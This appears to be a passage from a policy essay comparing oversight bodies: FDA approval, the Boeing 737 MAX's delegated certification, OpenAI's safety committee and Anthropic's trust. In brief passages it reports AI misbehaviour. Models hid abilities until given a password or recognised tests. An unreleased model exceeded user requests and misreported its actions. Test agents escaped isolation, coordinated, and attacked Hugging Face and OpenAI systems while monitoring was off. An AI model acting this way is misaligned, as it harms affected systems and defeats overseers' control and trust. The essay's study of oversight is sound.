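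A regulator's closeness to a company may be a bigger danger than the fees the company pays it. In November 2020 the FDA asked a panel of outside experts about aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. Ten of the eleven members said the main trial in its favour was not good enough evidence that it worked, and the other was uncertain. The panel could only advise, and the FDA approved the drug in June 2021. Three members resigned in protest, and congressional investigators later criticised how closely FDA staff had worked with Biogen. Patient groups had also wanted the drug, so Biogen was not the only source of pressure.

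The FDA is therefore at most partly captured. The industry has bought faster decisions, and some of them seem to have been worse as a result, but companies still abandon most of their drugs because they can't produce the evidence the FDA requires.

### Tutt's FDA for algorithms

Tutt, then a lawyer at the US Justice Department writing in a personal capacity, argued that machine-learning systems resemble drugs because both can do serious harm in ways that even their makers can't predict without careful trials. He proposed a federal agency that would sort algorithms into types, from fixed sets of instructions to systems that can improve themselves, and would leave most of them alone. The most opaque and dangerous would need the agency's approval before sale. The agency could also approve a system only for one use, such as driving on highways, and penalise anyone who sold it for another.

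One of his sample standards requires a self-driving car to have fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, with 95 percent confidence. Proving this would be very expensive. A car whose true rate was exactly at the limit would still have a 5 percent chance of driving 265 million miles without a fatal accident, so the company would need to drive at least that far without one to meet the standard. A hundred cars driving day and night at 40 miles an hour would take more than seven years, and a major software update might mean starting again. A regulator would have to accept simulations or count less serious accidents instead, and would need to know how well those predict fatal ones.

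Tutt preferred one central agency to several specialist ones because the same algorithm might one day drive a car and fly a plane. He accepted that concentrating power could make regulatory capture easier but thought dividing it would more likely lead to incoherence and inaction. The AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of technology companies, took the idea seriously but warned of "check-box certification" and capture. The free-market R Street Institute objected to the whole approach in *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”*.

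The FDA gained most of its powers after disasters, and Tutt wanted Congress to act on AI before one happened. This is a reasonable hope, but the history also shows how hard it is to write a good approval law in advance. After a drug killed more than 100 people, Congress passed a law in 1938 that still let companies hand out untested drugs as experiments.

Courts have since ruled out the protection from dismissal that Tutt wanted. He admired the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, whose single director the president could remove only for cause, and suggested a multi-member commission if judges objected to that design. The Supreme Court struck down the director's protection in 2020, and its 2026 ruling on the Federal Trade Commission makes it doubtful that members of a commission could be protected either. The FDA's commissioner has never had this protection, and the agency has relied instead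 on its legal powers, career scientists and reputation.

### What approval of frontier models would need

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Carson Ezell doubted that drug-style approval would suit frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models) without considerable adaptation. *Certified Safe*, which draws on their paper, is more hopeful and sets out a full procedure based mainly on how American regulators certify aircraft.

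Under this plan, a developer must get permission before training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It has to describe the model, predict its abilities at several points during training, and show that nobody can easily steal it. The regulator monitors the training and can pause it if the model is much more capable than predicted. Meanwhile, the developer and the regulator agree on a list of safety requirements and a test for each. The developer can release the model only after it passes these tests, and only for the uses listed in its certificate.

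To work, an FDA for AI would need a defined product, agreed tests, control over use before approval, and penalties large enough to deter cheating. As of 2026, the United States has only partly defined the product and lacks the other three.

Drug approval covers a particular substance at a particular dose for a particular illness, whereas an AI model is a file of numbers that its developer, and sometimes its users, can retrain or connect to other software. *Certified Safe* proposes regulating the model itself, because that is the easiest thing to identify, and using the computing threshold to select the riskiest models. No known model had reached the threshold in August 2024, but developers have since passed it, and it will become a worse guide to risk as they get more efficient. The computing needed for a given level of performance has been halving about every eight months. At that rate,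 after two years a developer could match a model at the threshold with an eighth of the computing and avoid review.

Computing keeps getting cheaper. *Certified Safe* cites a forecast that the cost of training a model as capable as one at the threshold would fall from over $150 million to $1 million by 2028. The regulator would have to lower the threshold to catch dangerous models, but raise it to avoid reviewing thousands of small developers. It could instead set several thresholds, with stricter rules at each higher one, but somebody would need to keep revising them.

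The biggest gap between drug approval and AI approval is in testing. Carpenter and Ezell pointed out that drug trials involve "large samples and well-defined risks". A trial can estimate how often a pill causes heart problems because thousands of patients take the same pill and doctors know what to look for. Nobody can run a comparable trial of whether a model will help someone make a biological weapon five years from now. The people at risk might never have used the model, so the developer couldn't learn about the danger by monitoring its customers.

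A model may also behave differently under test. Volkswagen put software in 11 million cars that reduced emissions in laboratory tests but not on the road. Researchers have shown that a developer can train a model to hide an ability until it sees a password, and some models can recognise a test though no one intended them to. AI companies and government institutes now run many more safety tests than in 2024, but they have no common set of tests that a model must pass, and each company still sets its own limits. A regulator with this veto today would have to improvise the standard for approval.

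It also could not stop a company from using a model before approval. The American children harmed by thalidomide were exposed through experimental use, which the 1938 law barely restricted. The closest equivalent in AI is internal use, when a company uses a new model for its own software and research before releasing it. *Certified Safe* rates secret internal use as one of the hardest problems to solve, because copying a file is easy and the rewards could be enormous. In the US, a company needs no general approval to train a frontier model, use it internally or release it, although some bills in Congress would change this.

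To deter cheating, the penalty has to grow as the chance of getting caught shrinks. Suppose a company could make $1 billion by using a model without permission, and the regulator had a one in five chance of finding out. Only a penalty above $5 billion would make the violation unprofitable on average. Protecting and rewarding employees who report violations would raise the odds of discovery. A Volkswagen employee finally told regulators about the company's software for cheating emissions tests, against instructions from supervisors.

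Carpenter and Ezell emphasised another source of regulators' power over drug companies. New drugs earn more than old ones, so a company will need the FDA's goodwill for its next application. AI developers depend even more on new products, because rivals overtake a leading model within about a year. The threat of slower approvals should therefore be very effective, but it would fail if a developer believed that its next model would put it permanently ahead, because later approvals would then matter little to it. Congress has not yet created an approval system for AI, so nobody knows how developers would respond to one.

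A false approval could also be harder to reverse for an AI model than for a drug. The FDA recovered the remaining 234 gallons of the 1937 elixir, but nobody can recall a model once its developer has published it for download.

Only a few companies can afford to train frontier models, so an AI regulator might have just a handful of applications at once. That would be a large advantage over the FDA, which oversees about 20,000 prescription drugs and tens of thousands of facilities. Finding people to review the applications would be harder, since only about 5 percent of Americans with a doctorate in AI work in government.

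### The AI that the FDA already approves

The FDA has authorised well over 1,000 medical devices that use AI, many of them for reading scans. It cleared most of them through the 510(k) route, which requires the company to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, often without a new clinical trial. The company still can't sell the device until the FDA clears it. Devices without a suitable predecessor go through a fuller review, and the riskiest need evidence closer to what the FDA demands for a drug.

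Comparing a new device with an earlier one saves time but can let standards drift. The earlier device may have qualified by its similarity to an even older one, which might not have used AI at all. Small differences at each step can add up to a large one between the first device and the last. A company might therefore get a larger total change accepted through a series of small requests than through one large request, much like the proposer in Ali and colleagues' model of legislative votes.

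Software updates raised a different problem, because a company might need a new clearance each time it improved its algorithm. Since December 2022, the law has let a company include in its original application a plan describing the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what results they must achieve. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without seeking another clearance. This works for a program that looks for strokes in brain scans, since a better version still does the same job and the company can measure its errors against known cases. The developer of a general-purpose model often can't predict what the next version will be able to do, so it could write a useful plan only for minor changes.

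## The Boeing 737 MAX and delegated certification

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of a new airliner before airlines can carry passengers in it. It approved the Boeing 737 MAX on 8 March 2017. Two of the aircraft later crashed, the second on 10 March 2019, and all 346 people on board them died. The FAA could legally have refused the design, but it let Boeing's employees do most of the checking and approved a flight-control system that its own engineers didn't understand.

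### MCAS and the two crashes

The MAX was the twelfth new version of an airliner from 1967. Boeing wanted it to compete with Airbus's A320neo and gave it larger engines, which made it less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If a sensor showed the nose pointing too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one.

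*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes what happened when that sensor failed. In October 2018 a Lion Air mechanic in Indonesia fitted a refurbished sensor that gave false readings. On the next flight MCAS kept pushing the nose down until a third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, told the crew to cut the power to the stabiliser. The captain didn't record this in the maintenance log. On 29 October a different crew fought MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 another false reading set off MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off with 157 people on board.

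Boeing already had a safer version of MCAS on a refuelling tanker it built for the US Air Force. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and let pilots override it by pulling back on the stick. On the MAX, pilots had to carry out an emergency procedure to stop MCAS, which their manual didn't mention.

### Boeing employees who worked for the FAA

American law lets the FAA authorise a group of a manufacturer's employees to check designs on the agency's behalf. Boeing paid these employees, but they were supposed to represent the FAA. The FAA divided the work of certifying the MAX into separate plans and chose which ones to delegate. In late 2013 it had delegated 28 of 87 plans. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, and by March 2017 all of them, according to the Seattle Times's account of an official timeline, reprinted in The Columbian.

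The FAA originally kept the authority to approve two safety analyses that covered MCAS. In December 2016 it accepted Boeing's latest version of one and let Boeing give final approval. In January 2017 it rejected a draft of the other because of errors, and at the same time let Boeing approve the corrected version. It certified the aircraft two months later.

A former FAA engineer told the Seattle Times, in an article that The Daily Herald reprinted, that managers constantly pressed staff to reconsider which work they had kept at the FAA instead of delegating to Boeing. When staff ran out of time to review a document, managers sometimes signed it themselves or sent it back to Boeing. The managers, not the technical experts, made the final decisions on delegation.

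### What Boeing told the FAA

Boeing told the FAA about MCAS, but in ways that made it easy to overlook. At a briefing in May 2012, only two lines in 482 slides mentioned it, according to Insurance Journal (2020). In June 2013, Boeing employees worried in writing that calling MCAS a new function could bring "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system that also moved the stabiliser. A Boeing employee who represented the FAA approved the plan.

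Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each MAX if the FAA required pilots of the previous 737 to train in a simulator. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft and had an option on 191 more, so that requirement could have cost Boeing almost $400 million.

Boeing denies hiding MCAS and says it repeatedly named the system to regulators and called it new. The House committee accepted that some of Boeing's documents did so. Boeing's later omissions are harder to defend. MCAS originally worked only at high speed and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. On 30 March 2016 two senior managers approved a more powerful version that also worked at low speed. About three hours later Boeing's chief technical pilot asked an FAA official to let the company remove MCAS from the flight manual. The official agreed, believing the original design was still in use.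 The committee couldn't establish whether the pilot knew about the redesign.

In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and he judged the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots will react within four seconds. Boeing recorded the result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA, although no rule required it to.

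It was mainly Boeing that judged MCAS to be a minor change, because the FAA relied on manufacturers to point out which changes mattered (Gates, *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*, 2021). The FAA concentrated instead on the engines, spoilers and landing gear (AIN, *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA*, 2020). During certification, the FAA and Boeing produced 88 "issue papers" on features that needed special attention, but none was specifically about MCAS.

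The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and foreign regulators, judged in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that the FAA would probably have required an issue paper if its technical staff had fully understood MCAS. That paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots use to raise the nose. The FAA did not do its own detailed analysis of MCAS until January 2019, after the first crash. Several of its engineers said that nobody had shown them how the whole system worked before then.

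### Why the approval requirement failed

The FAA might have failed because its officials wanted to please Boeing, because they lacked the staff and expertise to check the design, or because Boeing withheld information they needed. Some evidence supports each explanation.

The House committee called the failure "regulatory capture". Its strongest evidence is that FAA managers sometimes overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, for example on protecting the 787, another Boeing airliner, from lightning. Staff surveys also suggest that something was wrong:

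| Survey | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Boeing's FAA representatives who perceived "undue pressure" (2016) | 39% |
| Boeing's FAA representatives who feared consequences if they reported it (2016) | 29% |
| FAA safety staff who believed that safety concerns would not be addressed (2020 draft) | 49% |
| FAA safety staff who thought the agency delegated too much (2020 draft) | 43% |
| FAA safety staff who named fear of retribution as a reason for not reporting problems (2020 draft) | 34% |

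People with complaints may have been more likely to respond, so the true shares could be lower. The US Transportation Department's inspector general found that every formally reported case of undue pressure had a satisfactory outcome, according to ARY News' *Boeing kept authorities in the dark on key 737 MAX design changes*. But that is not very reassuring if more than a quarter of Boeing's representatives were afraid to report pressure.

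The evidence of ordinary capture is weaker for MCAS. The lightning dispute concerned another aircraft, and the investigators didn't show that any FAA official had understood the danger of MCAS and approved it anyway to help Boeing or their own career. Financial pressure is much easier to document inside Boeing.

Insurance Journal's *Global Safety Regulators Fault U.S., ‘Undue Pressure’ from Boeing* (2019) reports that the international panel concluded the FAA lacked the resources and expertise to vet the design changes fully. This shortage helps explain why the FAA delegated so much and rushed some of the rest. With more engineers, the FAA might have asked better questions, but it would still have needed the 2012 test result and the details of the redesign.

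Missing information is therefore the best immediate explanation, though Boeing was not the only reason it was missing. The FAA's own test pilots knew that MCAS had become more powerful, but the FAA engineer who reviewed its safety assessment did not know this when he recommended delegating the approval to Boeing.

The explanations overlap, because the FAA's lack of expertise made it depend on Boeing's. The FAA judged the MAX largely on Boeing's analysis, so it adopted Boeing's view of which parts were dangerous. Such dependence can have much the same effect as capture, because even honest officials can approve a dangerous system when they rely on the developer's estimate of the risk.

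### The case for delegation

Commercial flying in the United States became very safe while the FAA was delegating work to manufacturers. Even the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General began its critical 2021 audit by noting the FAA's excellent historical record. Few people outside Boeing know a 737's flight controls as well as the engineers who design them, and the FAA can't hire a second set of experts for every part of every aircraft. If it tried, it might spend its time on routine paperwork instead of the riskiest changes.

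MCAS provides good evidence for part of this argument, because the Boeing employees who represented the FAA noticed the problem. In December 2015, one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test flight, a representative asked about faulty readings, and a colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately if the readings were wrong. It did not shut down in either crash. The representative also raised the danger of repeated activation, but Boeing's test pilots and other colleagues discounted the concerns, and nobody passed them on to the FAA.

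Delegation had given the work to people with enough expertise to find the flaw, but they worked for Boeing, whose schedule and costs their objections would affect. DOT OIG concluded that Boeing's arrangements didn't make them adequately independent. Factories in Gujarat had similar power over their pollution auditors until the auditors were assigned centrally and paid from a central pool. The FAA could do the same by paying Boeing's representatives itself, or it could at least control their appointment and dismissal and require them to report safety doubts directly to it. The same issue arises for bank supervisors who work inside banks and for the private verification organisations in some AI bills.

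Ending delegation wouldn't necessarily have prevented the MAX crashes. The FAA didn't delegate the two MCAS safety analyses until a few months before certification, and an FAA employee agreed to remove MCAS from the manual. The international panel thought that the FAA had delegated too much but wanted to improve the system, not replace it, according to AVweb's *Review Panel*. Improving the system seems right, although aviation's good record is weaker evidence about new software than about familiar parts. DOT OIG found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA's guidance didn't adequately cover new technology in an old model.

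The FAA wasn't entirely free to choose how much to delegate, either. Negroni points out in *Investigation Shows Early Deception by Boeing on 737 Max* that, shortly before the first crash, Congress gave manufacturers more scope to certify their own products despite the agency's opposition.

### The grounding

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA could have grounded the MAX. Instead, on 7 November 2018, it issued an emergency directive that didn't mention MCAS, and airlines kept flying the plane. Boeing told airlines about the system three days later.

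China was the first country to ground the aircraft after the Ethiopian crash. The European Union and Canada also grounded it before the FAA did on 13 March 2019, three days after the crash. The House committee described the FAA as the last aviation authority to do so.

Having several veto bodies helped after the second crash, which nobody could hide from them, but it had not helped at the approval stage. Boeing's employees had planned to describe MCAS to the European regulator in the same way as to the FAA, so a second regulator could easily miss the same danger. Extra veto bodies are most useful when they have their own sources of information.

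The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months. Boeing had to address MCAS's reliance on one sensor, its repeated commands and how far it could move the stabiliser, all of which FAA (2022) listed among the design problems. The new version of MCAS uses both sensors. This time the FAA itself decided whether the design changes met its rules, according to HSToday, and a technical advisory board examined Boeing's revised safety assessment. The FAA let the aircraft return to service on 18 November 2020 and published its report on pilot training the same day.

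Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests even during this closer review. The tests measured how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, and Boeing had withheld its 2012 result on the same question. China didn't let the MAX fly again until 2023, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wins FAA approval to ramp up 737 Max production*.

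Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act at the end of 2020. The law extended whistleblower protection to manufacturers' employees, ordered an expert review of delegated certification and allowed larger penalties for putting undue pressure on the FAA's representatives. HSToday reported that Boeing had settled cases alleging such pressure for only $1.21 million. In June 2026, two of the 14 recommendations from the 2021 audit were still open, including one to update the rule for certifying new versions of existing aircraft.

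### The production limit

In January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in mid-air. In response, the FAA limited Boeing to building 38 MAX aircraft a month, a restriction that *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow* (Khaleej Times, 2026) called unprecedented. Boeing had briefly built more than 50 a month before the crashes.

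The production limit probably gave Boeing a much stronger reason to improve than a fine did. The FAA sought $3.1 million over alleged violations between September 2023 and February 2024, according to Fortune (2025), little more than three of the discounts Boeing had promised Southwest. Boeing has orders for thousands of aircraft and loses income from each one it can't deliver on time. A production limit also lets airlines keep flying the aircraft they already have, so a regulator can keep it in place longer than a grounding without disrupting travel.

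The FAA raised the production limit to 42 in October 2025 and approved a rate of 47 in May 2026. The agency said it had first conducted extensive reviews of the production lines, according to AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing's Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says*. DOT OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues Are Not Effective*, an October 2024 audit, had cast doubt on the agency's ability to judge those lines.

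The FAA has been no quicker to approve new versions of the MAX. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the agency certified the smallest, the MAX 7, on 3 August 2026, after additional tests and design changes and nearly ten years after Boeing unveiled it. *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reported that in late November Boeing still had to complete an FAA audit before it could deliver aircraft from a new production line.

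The FAA has returned some certification work to Boeing. After the crashes, it stopped letting the company issue the certificate that each finished MAX needs before it can fly. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued these certificates in alternating weeks. Over eight months, the FAA found comparable production quality in Boeing's weeks and its own, and it announced that Boeing would issue all the certificates from 20 July (FAA, 2026).

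The FAA's comparison was a sensible way to test delegation before expanding it, and other regulators could copy it. But Boeing knew about the comparison, so its staff had a reason to be unusually careful. The trial also covered only the final check on each finished aircraft, so it couldn't show whether Boeing's representatives would now tell the FAA about a doubt over a new design, which they failed to do with MCAS.

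## OpenAI's board and Anthropic's trust

OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers of frontier models, have each given some power over the company to people who aren't supposed to profit from its decisions. A committee of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI can halt the release of a model, and a trust helps choose most of Anthropic's directors.

Neither body is external as a court or the FAA is, since each sits inside a structure its company designed and gets most of its information from that company. OpenAI's committee has a real veto but is only partly external. The nonprofit is a separate legal entity from the business, but almost the same people sit on both boards. Anthropic's trust is more external, since its trustees don't run the company or own a stake in it, but they can't block the release of a model.

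### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had lost its confidence. It could do this because, under a structure Altman had helped design, the nonprofit's directors controlled the business and had no duty to increase profits for shareholders.

TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* describes how Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, pressed for Altman's return after the board dismissed him. So did venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff, many of whom held valuable shares in the company, which was worth more than $80 billion. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman was chief executive again five days after his dismissal, and two of the directors who had removed him resigned.

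The directors gave way because they could dismiss Altman but couldn't make anyone else stay. No court had ruled that they exceeded their powers. If the staff had left, the nonprofit would have controlled a company with few employees, while its former staff built the same systems at Microsoft, outside the nonprofit's control. Romer and Rosenthal's voters faced a similar difficulty when rejecting a budget would have left their schools with no money.

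The directors who dismissed Altman said he hadn't been consistently candid with them but gave the public few details. The law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI hired to review the episode, concluded in 2024 that the directors had acted within their discretion but that his conduct hadn't required dismissal. Staff and investors forced the directors to reverse the decision, which may please anyone who thinks it was a mistake. They would probably have forced the reversal of a justified dismissal too, because they stood to lose money either way.

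The crisis is weaker evidence about vetoes over particular models, because the directors removed a popular chief executive rather than blocking a release. The removal put everyone's shares at risk. Delaying one model by a few weeks costs staff and investors much less, so they have less reason to revolt.

### What the attorneys general obtained

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. The nonprofit kept the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, could have challenged the plan. They agreed not to object in return for 20 concessions, according to *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private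 Gain, a coalition that had criticised the plan.

This resembles the veto bargaining that Cameron studied, since the attorneys general changed the plan without blocking it. The coalition still thought the outcome was contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission, but considered it a substantial improvement on the company's first proposal.

The most important concession, set out in the California Department of Justice's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), requires the corporation's directors to consider only the mission when they deal with safety and security. They may take shareholders' financial interests into account only in other decisions. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity.

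Other concessions concern independence. Within a year, the nonprofit had to have at least two directors who didn't sit on the corporation's board, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware's attorney general also gets advance notice of significant changes to OpenAI's governance. Meta could end its Oversight Board by letting the funding lapse, but OpenAI would have to break or renegotiate its agreements with two states to undo these concessions.

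### The Safety and Security Committee

The veto belongs to the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee. In 2024 OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* named four members: Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, who became its chair; Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. The company's leaders brief the committee on safety evaluations before major releases. At that time the committee shared with the full board the authority to delay a release.

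The 2025 agreements gave the committee a clearer power of its own. It can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, and can halt a release if necessary. The agreements also provide for a contract giving the committee the right to approve the corporation's actions on safety and security. Kolter can observe the corporation's board meetings but isn't a member of that board.

The committee has used its power at least twice. In May 2026, Kolter testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" of a model, according to the September update of Not For Private Gain (2026). He said that its questions or requests for data had held up a release on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back.

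This is good evidence that the veto has some practical effect, and it comes from a coalition motivated to look for failures. But the coalition lacked details about when and why the committee had acted, so outsiders can't tell whether the committee kept a dangerous model from the public or waited a few days for a missing test. A "request" may also mean that the committee never had to test what would happen if OpenAI refused.

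A better-known delay seems to have been OpenAI's own choice rather than a veto. In late September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release as early as October. TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* reported that in internal tests the model went beyond what users had asked, sometimes without permission, and appeared more deceptive than GPT-6 about what it had done. The company's safety head, Saachi Jain, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* also described the delay as OpenAI's choice. The committee may still have influenced the decision indirectly, if OpenAI expected a refusal.

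### Harm before release

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had meant to isolate about 1,200 AI agents from one another, but they found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. They also got into OpenAI's own research systems.

Staff had several chances to stop this. Not For Private Gain recounted that on 27 June OpenAI's responders connected suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. OpenAI's software for monitoring its models' reasoning wasn't running during the tests.

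A power to halt releases couldn't have prevented the attack, because OpenAI hadn't released the models. The committee's right of approval might have covered the decision to resume testing, but OpenAI hasn't published the contract or explained what counts as a safety and security action. It isn't publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation afterwards.

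The committee would have struggled to discover the problem alone. Its members work part-time, and the coalition found no public evidence that the nonprofit had hired anyone to help them oversee the corporation. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the corporation "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization", even though the nonprofit can veto safety decisions.

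The committee also lacks a settled standard. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, dates from April 2025 and doesn't mention the committee's power to require safeguards. It left the safeguards for the most dangerous level of ability to a later update. By September 2026 OpenAI had placed a forthcoming model, Astra, at that level for hacking but had not made the update. The company had paused some training and promised new safeguards, but anyone reviewing the model had to judge measures that OpenAI was still working out.

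### How independent the committee is

In September 2026 Kolter was still the only director of the nonprofit who didn't also sit on the corporation's board. OpenAI had until late October to name a second. The two directors who joined in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, sat on both boards, and each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

This overlap weakens the nonprofit's power to dismiss the corporation's directors, because most of the people who hold that power would be dismissing themselves. The overlap matters less for halting a release, since the committee's chair isn't on the corporation's board, but the other members could still face a conflict between their two roles.

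The nonprofit also has its own financial interest. Its stake in OpenAI is worth close to $200 billion, and it plans to fund causes such as medical research. If a long delay reduced OpenAI's value by 5 percent, the nonprofit would lose about $10 billion that it could have spent on those causes. Directors who care about the mission could sincerely see this as a reason to release a model. The California agreement forbids them to consider this loss in a safety decision, but it would be very hard to prove that one of them had.

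OpenAI may sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that the committee's contractual rights would survive the sale. The nonprofit must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or to weaker voting rights for itself, which would give them some time to respond.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

All seven of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI. During OpenAI's 2023 crisis, worried investors and customers asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it couldn't.

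Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and in 2023 it added the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust holds Class T stock, a special class whose only important power is to elect and remove certain directors. The number of these directors would increase gradually (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). The increases depended on dates and how much money Anthropic raised, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

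The trust has five seats. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs it. Other members include Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. Christopher Stubbs, a physicist and former Harvard dean, joined in October 2026, as CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reported.

Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, and under the 2023 design the trustees elect their own successors for one-year terms. The other trustees decide on renewals; if the company did, such short terms would give trustees little protection. The trust can't sell its share or earn anything from it, so trustees don't gain financially when Anthropic does.

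In May 2025 the trust put Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings on Anthropic's board. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, called him an ideal addition, according to Advanced Television's *Netflix’s Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025). In April 2026 the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Anthropic then announced that the trust's appointees were a majority of the board, as noted by Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor who has followed the trust. These appointments show that the trust works when the company likes its choices, but not whether it could impose a director whom Anthropic's leaders opposed.

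### What the share offering revealed

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explain the five classes of stock described in the company's filings.

| Class | Main holders | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes the Class T directors |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1 percent on general shareholder matters |
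| A | Public investors and other shareholders | 49.9 percent on general shareholder matters |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires it |

Class T directors fill a majority of the seats, but the trust may not fully control that majority. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust elects three of the seven directors by itself and other shareholders, led by the founders, elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. The Reuters account in The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* says only that the trust will elect a majority. If HeadTopics' more detailed description is right, the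 trustees can't win a majority against the founders' wishes.

The trust has also made it easier for the founders to control the nominating committee. Because the trust chooses most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and doesn't need an independent nominating committee. Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee.

Anthropic has said that large enough majorities of its shareholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that the company had never shown that the trust could do anything its shareholders disliked. Its author then obtained Anthropic's corporate charter from the State of Delaware. In 2024 *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reported that changing the trust without the trustees' consent also required the approval of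 75 percent of the board, although the trust agreement was still unpublished.

If that rule still applies, it protects the trust fairly well. On a board of seven, 75 percent means six directors, so two directors loyal to the trust could block a change. Outside investors probably couldn't make one without the founders' votes either. The trust is therefore better protected from investors than *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* suggested, but this protection depends heavily on the founders.

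### Electing directors and blocking a model

The trust can't order Anthropic to hold back a model, and it can't dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. It gives advice on particular decisions about AI risk. To stop a release that the company wanted, the trustees would have to learn about the danger and then persuade the directors or replace some of them. The board would then have to overrule Amodei. The model could already be in use by then.

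Anthropic's directors, including those chosen by the trust, must balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's public purpose and the interests of people it affects, with no known exception for safety. OpenAI's directors must ignore shareholders' returns when they decide safety questions. Anthropic warned investors that its mission could lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities, but the warning only makes such decisions easier to defend.

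Electing directors has an advantage over a veto because directors influence a company's budget, its executives' pay and many decisions that a veto body would never see. A board that cares about safety might prevent the conditions that produce a dangerous model, while a committee that only reviews releases would see the model after it was built. The directors' influence works slowly, though, and only if they remain independent after years of working with the executives.

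If the trust tried to force Amodei out, it could face the same kind of revolt that OpenAI's directors did. Anthropic's staff, like OpenAI's, would own valuable shares, and the founders could use their voting power against the trust. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told reporters that the trust could hold Anthropic accountable on safety only up to a point. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, expected the real test to come when benefiting the public becomes expensive.

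### Anthropic's delayed training run

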